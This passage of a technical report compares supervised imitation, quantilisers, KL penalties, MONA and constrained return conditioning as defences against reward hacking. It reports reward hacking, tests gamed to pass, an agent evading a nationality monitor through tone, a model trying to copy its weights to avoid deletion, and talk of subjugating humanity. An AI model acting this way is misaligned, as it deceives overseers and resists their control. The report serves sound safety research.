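where the average is over the episodes that π produces. The weighted distribution is π*(τ) = β(τ) · exp(R(τ)/b) / Z, with Z chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(τ) and substituting it into J gives

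J(π) = b · log Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. The best policy under the penalty is therefore exactly the exponentially weighted imitator. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

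The earlier derivation for advantage-weighted regression gave this result for single actions. It also holds for whole episodes when all the randomness comes from the policy, as when a language model writes an answer. A return-conditioned model can produce the same distribution if the program first draws a return R with probability proportional to its frequency times exp(R/b), then conditions the model on that return.

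So one kind of supervised improvement and one kind of reinforcement learning aim at the same policy, including the 98% rate of reward hacking in the example above. Calling the supervised method imitation does not make that policy safer. However, a supervised agent can copy a log that developers can inspect first, and a log of 10,000 episodes has only a 1% chance of containing a hack that occurs once in a million episodes. An agent that keeps collecting episodes has many more chances to find the hack, and this includes a supervised agent that trains on its own attempts.

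The contrast is sharper with a quantiliser. Sampling from the top tenth gives a KL divergence of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit for KL measured with natural logarithms). An agent limited only to a KL of 2.3 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 20%, whereas the quantiliser could raise it only to one in 100,000. KL limits the average change over all episodes, so it can allow a large increase in rare disasters that the quantiliser prevents by limiting the change for every episode.

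AWR similarly caps each weight at 20, so an action's probability in the ideal policy rises by a factor of at most 20 divided by the average weight in that state. A lower cap would bring the method closer to a quantiliser at each step, but the factors would still multiply over the episode.

An unconstrained critic has no comparable limit, because the agent can always take an overrated action that the data never contained. Much of the safety difference therefore comes from how far a method lets the agent depart from trusted behaviour, which only partly corresponds to whether the method is supervised.

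### When the trusted policy is itself a copy

All these bounds are relative to a base policy, which in practice is a network's imperfect imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the imitator and still do things the people would never do. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because it can't rule the action out. An agent that matches the imitator exactly also takes the action 0.1% of the time, so its KL divergence is zero from the imitator but infinite from the people.

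Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap can be serious for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives simpler ones more weight. Each explanation has a variant that fits the demonstrations equally well, because it makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and only then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If the variant takes 30 more bits to describe, it has about a billionth of the original's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward for a one-time penalty of about 21 nats, however long it goes on acting.

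More demonstrations barely help. They make simple unprecedented events harder to find, but the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof concerns a form of reasoning that no computer can carry out exactly, so it doesn't directly predict what a real network will do.

To test part of the argument in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by another model, and the agent had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, which made mutual silence a safe source of reward. The agent used much of its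 budget early on to establish the silence. After that, further silence was likely under Mixtral, so continuing it used very little of the budget.

Ten nats correspond to a pattern that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just said, "I didn't want to bother you." The trained teacher was therefore probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. Another language model that compared transcripts preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

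Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies, so a small average divergence per token can hide a complete change of behaviour. The experiment was small, with three usable runs at each budget, and a teacher giving empty replies is not catastrophic. But the result supports the central step of the argument, that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show, with little divergence.

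A quantiliser would be less exposed to this risk. If Mixtral produced such a silence once in 22,000 conversations, sampling from the top tenth would raise the rate to at most one in 2,200. But that limit would still depend on how often Mixtral produces such silences, not on how often real teachers do.

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing the imitator instead. Their pessimistic version keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. In the robot's corridor, it might work like this:

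| | Turn left | Turn right | Force the fire door | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Second explanation | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the true explanation is in the set, which is very likely with suitable settings, no action gets a higher probability than people would give it. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to people. Requests for help become rarer over time. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a simple ensemble of networks where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also expect avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

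### More capability, more danger

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantiliser is dangerous in proportion to its power. An ordinary person is unlikely to take over the world but equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, and so is a model that imitates people. Lowering q makes both outcomes more likely. A low q also requires a lot of computation, because the natural way to build a quantiliser is to sample about 1/q plans and take the best. Finding a plan that the model produces once in a billion attempts takes about a billion samples.

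One reply is that a quantiliser is meant to be safer than an agent that maximises reward, not than the imitator it starts from. It can also be worth using if good plans are much more common than disastrous ones. If one plan in 100 solves the problem and one in ten billion is a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 raises the risk of disaster to at most one in 100 million. But if one plan in 1,000 is a disaster, the risk with the same q could be as high as one in ten.

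The objection is therefore right about the bound but doesn't settle whether quantilisers are useful. They suit tasks where performance slightly better than a human's is enough, but offer little for tasks that no demonstrator comes close to solving. People most want superhuman systems for those harder tasks.

### Asking a predictor for superhuman work

An imitator may also imitate something other than a person. Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of what would appear in its training data, and ask what happens when the operator requests unusually good work. An exceptionally strong chess game would almost certainly have been played by people in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Requests for excellent research could likewise make it more probable that the predicted author is an AI.

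Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose one document in 1,000 comes from an AI, and the requested quality appears in 10% of the AI documents but only 0.001% of the human ones. Then 91% of the documents that meet the request come from an AI. Conditioning on the requested quality selects for AI authorship in the same way that conditioning on return selected for lucky gambles.

The risk is that the imagined AI has harmful goals. Asked for a complete solution to AI safety, the model might treat a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers as the most likely source, and predict what that AI would write. The model could do this without being superintelligent or having seen such an AI in its data. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, without a remedy, the approach is safe only if dangerous AI was already unlikely.

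They suggest asking specifically for human work, for example by attaching dates and sources to every training document so that the operator can specify an author and a time. They still consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. That judgement depends on the model really being a predictor, and they list several other possibilities, including an agent that pursues power while appearing to predict.

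### Are predictors free of goals?

Some researchers make a stronger claim for predictors, that they are "goal-agnostic". They mean that the system has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input, and that it is very unlikely to behave badly by default. It may produce the moves of a chess player who wants to win, but only because the input calls for them.

The defence is that prediction training scores each output separately, so a network that distorted one prediction to influence the world later would do worse on that prediction, and training would correct it. Broad data also discourage fixed preferences. A network trained on both ordinary chess and a version in which players try to lose their pieces can't carry a fixed preference for keeping pieces from one game to the other. With data from millions of different authors, programs and games, hardly any preference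 would improve every prediction. Training also wouldn't reward a network without such preferences for hiding its workings, which would make it easier for researchers to inspect.

Reinforcement learning with a late, sparse reward constrains the network much less than supervised learning does, because many different internal goals could earn the same score. On this view, a return-conditioned policy is safer than one trained directly to maximise the same reward, because the requested return remains an input that the operator can change.

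Critics accept much of this but doubt how far it extends. A predictor told to act as a determined agent can be as dangerous as the agent it predicts, and people will build such predictors because they can finish long tasks without supervision. Anyone with access to the model can also give it a harmful goal. One critic adds that a powerful system with no goals might lack the motivation to check its actions for irreversible side effects. Hubinger and colleagues also note that when a model predicts its own output, almost any answer it gives will be correct, so the loss no longer constrains what it writes.

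The defence is weakest for the methods this report has described, because they also select which behaviour to imitate. Suppose the robot sometimes wedges a security door open at the start of its shift, which makes every later delivery faster. Plain imitation would reproduce this only as often as it appears in the log. But if the robot trains repeatedly on its best shifts, the filter keeps a larger share of the shifts in which it wedged the door, and the habit becomes more common. Although the loss scores each action separately within a round, selection over many rounds rewards early actions for their later effects, much as reinforcement learning does.

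## What have experiments found about safety and planning ability?

The bounds on quantilisers assume that the agent reproduces the trusted distribution exactly. Real agents learn from a limited number of demonstrations and copy them imperfectly, so Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In each, the agent trains on a proxy reward, while a separate true reward measures what the designer wants:

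| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What a reward maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | −1 per step until the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely |

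The quantilisers cloned the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of demonstrations by proxy reward, with five seeds for each percentage. The reward maximisers used three standard algorithms (PPO and two based on temporal-difference learning). All the maximisers earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilisers beat them on every task.

On the hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was clearly better than plain imitation, which clones all the demonstrations, but larger values of q made little difference. On the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilisation outperforms the baselines, but the reward maximisers are the only baselines it outperformed on all three tasks.

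The hopper probably did best because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the top 1% of episodes by proxy reward also scored well on the true reward. The amount of data may also have mattered, since the top 1% contains 38 episodes for the hopper but only 9 for the car and about 4 for pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, so a guarantee for the ideal quantiliser may help little when so few examples remain.

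The quantilisers learned from people, while the reward maximisers learned from their own trials. The experiment is therefore evidence for staying close to human behaviour, but it doesn't show whether supervised updates are safer than other updates on the same data.

### Supervised training can teach reward hacking

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on its own answers instead of human demonstrations. They built eight sets of questions, four for training and four for testing, on which a dishonest or unhelpful answer could earn the highest score. The training sets included questions that rewarded agreeing with the user's opinion. The test sets included a choice between correct code that failed a faulty test and useless code that passed it.

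In each of 15 rounds of expert iteration, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 100 questions from each training set five times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers. The rate of reward hacking on the test sets rose 2.6-fold on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point, for an email assistant that could hide a complaint about itself, to 19 points, for choosing code. In its private reasoning, the model also mentioned more often how someone would evaluate its answer.

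The limit on selection multiplies with each round, so fifteen rounds of picking the best of five answers allow a factor of about 30 billion. The limit also applies only to the questions used for selection. The hacking on the test sets came from how the network generalised, which a limit on selection doesn't cover.

Separate experiments used high-scoring answers from a version of GPT-4 told to seek approval. Fine-tuning the model on these answers, or just including them in the prompt, raised hacking on held-out tasks by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0 over the best comparison. Even honest and helpful examples raised it in most settings, perhaps because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The 2.6-fold figure compares the model before and after expert iteration, so it may include some of this effect. The training was also unusually favourable to hacking, because at least half of the questions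 allowed it and the hacks were easy to find.

Supervised training on hacks can also affect behaviour that has little to do with test scores. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes fine-tuning several models, including GPT-4.1, on low-quality answers that exploited a stated scoring rule. The dataset has 1,073 examples of 35 low-stakes tasks, filtered to exclude harmful answers. After training, some answers discussed subjugating humanity, and in others the model tried to copy its weights to avoid deletion.

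EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After supervised fine-tuning, the tendency to hack spread to other coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. A developer therefore can't predict from the training method alone how far a habit will spread.

### Would reinforcement learning have produced more hacking?

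Answering this would require training the same model in both ways, with the same prompts, flawed reward and number of samples, and then counting the hacks. EleutherAI found it harder than expected to elicit hacking with reinforcement learning, but its supervised models learned from examples of hacks, so the two results aren't comparable. Several 2026 studies come closer, but none of them isolates the difference:

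- Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, gave GRPO and rejection sampling the same prompts and the same answer checker. On counting problems, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy and copying correct answers 66.9%, or 70.1% with three rounds of fresh samples. The checker was accurate, so the experiment compares ability, not hacking. One extra GRPO run rewarded only the answer's format, and accuracy fell from the original model's 67.3% to 63.7%, but there was no matching supervised run.
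- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a reward that models could exploit, but compared only reinforcement methods. With 2 billion parameters, GRPO resisted hacking far better than DAPO and RLOO, another critic-free method. With 8 billion, DAPO did about as well as GRPO.
- *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, removed answers that looked like hacks, and fine-tuned on the rest. This gave the best true accuracy of the remedies tested on maths and code. The filter changed along with the update rule, so the filter may deserve the credit.
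- *HexIt* (2026) compared expert iteration with PPO and GRPO from the same starting policy, on the problem of dividing solid shapes into blocks. PPO and GRPO collapsed without a limit on how far the policy could move, and still made it worse with one. This is evidence about training stability, and says nothing about hacking.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the difference to be small in some cases. Suppose a checker gives an answer y a reward R of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and accepts a fraction p of the model's answers to a prompt. REINFORCE's average update is then

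E[ R · ∇ log π(y) ] = p · E[ ∇ log π(y) | accepted ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The average on the right is the update from copying accepted answers. For one prompt and one small step, the two methods therefore move the policy in the same direction, and differ only in how far.

Supervised learning and REINFORCE can give different results when supervised training keeps fitting the same batch. Suppose 20% of answers use a particular hack, 10% give the correct solution, and the checker accepts both but rejects the rest. Training the network to copy the accepted answers until it fits them exactly gives 67% hacks and 33% correct solutions. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, REINFORCE with fresh samples favours whichever accepted answer is already more common, so hacks rise above 67%. If the correct solution had been more common,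 REINFORCE would have favoured it instead. In this example, supervised learning produces fewer hacks than REINFORCE but still more than triples the original rate.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record can't reveal this problem. The record contains the prompts, the answers and the checker's decisions, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. The proof concerns reinforcement learning, but it depends on what the record contains, not on how the policy learns from it, so a developer who trains a policy to copy accepted answers would have the same difficulty.

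In the language-model experiment, the reward from the checker rose while true correctness fell. Auditing some accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct the updates reversed the trend. The analysis assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Some hacks need several steps that are harmless individually, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent these without requiring anyone to recognise them. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in state s to maximise

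r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), instead maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually follows. Training therefore never strengthens an action because of a reward that arrives later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

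Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first two, Gemini 1.5 Flash acted in two steps, and both methods used the same rewards at each step.

In the first setting, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned a reward for writing code that passed them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced simple tests that bad code could pass. MONA earned a lower training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern held on average over ten seeds.

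In the second setting, a loan decision, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was +1 for a matching decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

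Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this score without triggering a monitor for mentions of nationality. The rewritten text described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the later decision used the difference in tone. MONA scored about 0.4. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but left MONA's about the same.

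The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the block going in. The agent can score twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera. Agents trained with MONA did not learn to block the camera, but agents that optimised further ahead did.

### What a short horizon costs

In the first two settings, the reward that MONA gave up came from hacking, so losing it was harmless or even helpful. Losing reward does hurt when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not learn such a move.

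If approval equals the value expected when an expert takes over after the action, MONA provably earns at least as much reward as the expert. This is the policy-improvement theorem from the delivery robot's corridor, and it means MONA can do better than imitating the expert. But MONA may still miss the best plan. Like the one-step critics described earlier, it would choose the robot's side door over the corridor because approval assumes the expert will toss a coin in the corridor, although always turning left there would return more.

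MONA also does nothing to prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. MONA only removes the reward for planning multi-step hacks, so they can still appear if an agent takes the first step for other reasons.

MONA changes the optimisation horizon, which is a separate choice from the one between supervised and value-based learning. The language-model experiments used a policy-gradient algorithm with a learned value estimator, and the main grid experiment used value iteration, a form of dynamic programming. One could also build a supervised version:

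| | Later rewards count | Only the current reward and approval count |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Filtered cloning of the best episodes | Cloning actions with high reward plus approval |
| Reinforcement learning | Ordinary Q-learning or PPO | MONA |

A supervised method that uses whole-episode returns would still favour the camera hack. Each block in the hole earns a reward of 1, and every other step gives -0.01. A 10-step episode without the hack would return 0.91, and a 25-step episode with it would return 1.77, so filtered cloning would keep the hack if the data contained it.

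Bootstrapping after one step still accounts for later rewards, because the target includes an estimate of their value. Multi-step targets account for them too. MONA removes later rewards from the objective, so neither kind of target is short-sighted in MONA's sense.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model complete each episode and used the result as approval for the rewritten text. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

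Overseers can construct approval in several ways. In the most cautious, they predict how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action, so the agent learns only steps that people could build on. They can allow more by judging whether the action would help a capable agent, and more still by asking a stronger predictor or running a simulation. If they observe the real outcome instead, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Basing approval more on outcomes generally increases the measured reward and weakens the protection.

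In March 2026, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to explore this range by replacing exact approval with a learned one:

| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that the original team released, so they confirm the reported contrast but aren't an independent training run. The third row comes from a new experiment with 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. In the other 88% of episodes, the agent neither hacked nor did what the designer intended. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Most of the new configurations also used only one seed, so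 it is unclear whether longer training would bring back the ability or the hacking.

The learned approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking. Training these predictors requires labelled examples of the hack, so this approach loses MONA's main advantage, which is that nobody has to recognise the hack in advance.

### Return conditioning with a safety limit

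If the designer can measure the harm, they can limit it more directly. Each step then has a reward and also a cost, such as one for entering a forbidden area. The constrained Decision Transformer takes a requested total reward and a requested total cost, and updates both as the episode proceeds.

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the actual cost often differed from the requested one. Agents exceeded the limit on some tasks and were far too cautious on others. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), keeps the trained network and searches for better requests:

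1. Train a constrained Decision Transformer on a fixed log.
2. Start with a pair of requests already known to be safe.
3. Run some episodes and measure the average reward and cost.
4. Use these results to predict the reward and cost of other pairs, with a margin of uncertainty for each.
5. Try only pairs whose predicted cost stays below the limit even after adding the margin. Once the safe region is well explored, search it for the highest reward.

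The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smooth function from a few measurements and becomes less certain further away from them. The margin on trial j is

√( 2 log( |Z| · j² · π² / (6Δ) ) )

standard deviations, where |Z| is the number of candidate pairs, Δ is the allowed probability of failure and π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. With 400 candidates and Δ = 0.05, the margin on the tenth trial is 5.3 standard deviations.

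Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the expected cost stays within the limit for every pair tried. The guarantee covers the search itself, and training on a log involves no risky actions. But a limit on expected cost allows occasional bad episodes. If the limit is 20, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine of ten episodes and 200 in the tenth still meets it.

The theory also assumes that the environment is nearly deterministic and that the log covers the requested returns, as in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem. If the network can also fit the log well, the gap between requested and actual returns shrinks with the square root of the number of logged episodes. The search needs a safe starting pair, an accurate Gaussian process and a cost that changes gradually with the requests. The last assumption can fail. In Emmons and colleagues' walker experiment, a small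 change in the requested return made the actual return jump, and a similar jump in cost could take the agent over the limit without warning.

Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with six other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 20 and five runs each. The table counts the tasks on which a method's average cost exceeded the limit, and averages its reward over all nine. A reward of 0 matches the worst episode in the log and 1 the best:

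| Method | Approach | Tasks over the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | Return conditioning with a search over requests | 0 | 0.74 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | Return conditioning | 2 | 0.72 |
| CPQ | Critic that treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 1 | 0.00 |
| CCAC | Actor-critic that takes the limit as input | 5 | 0.56 |
| COptiDICE | Estimate of how often a good safe policy visits each state | 5 | 0.45 |
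| BEAR-Lag | Actor-critic with an adjustable cost penalty | 6 | 0.38 |
| BCQ-Lag | Critic with an adjustable cost penalty | 8 | 0.78 |

The two return-conditioned methods combined safety and reward better than the others. Even without a search, the constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the cost limit on only two tasks, by 12% on one and by 123% on the other, in which a four-legged robot moves in a circle. On the robot task, PLS reduced the cost to 23% below the limit, while the reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41.

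These results are encouraging for return conditioning, but PLS had the advantage of testing its requests in the environment, while the other methods used settings fixed in advance. Such a search is practical because a return-conditioned policy has only two numbers to adjust after training. Wachi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method finds nearly the best requests rather than nearly the best policy. In the delivery robot's second building, no request supported by the log produces the route from the dock to the mailroom, so even a perfect search would miss it.
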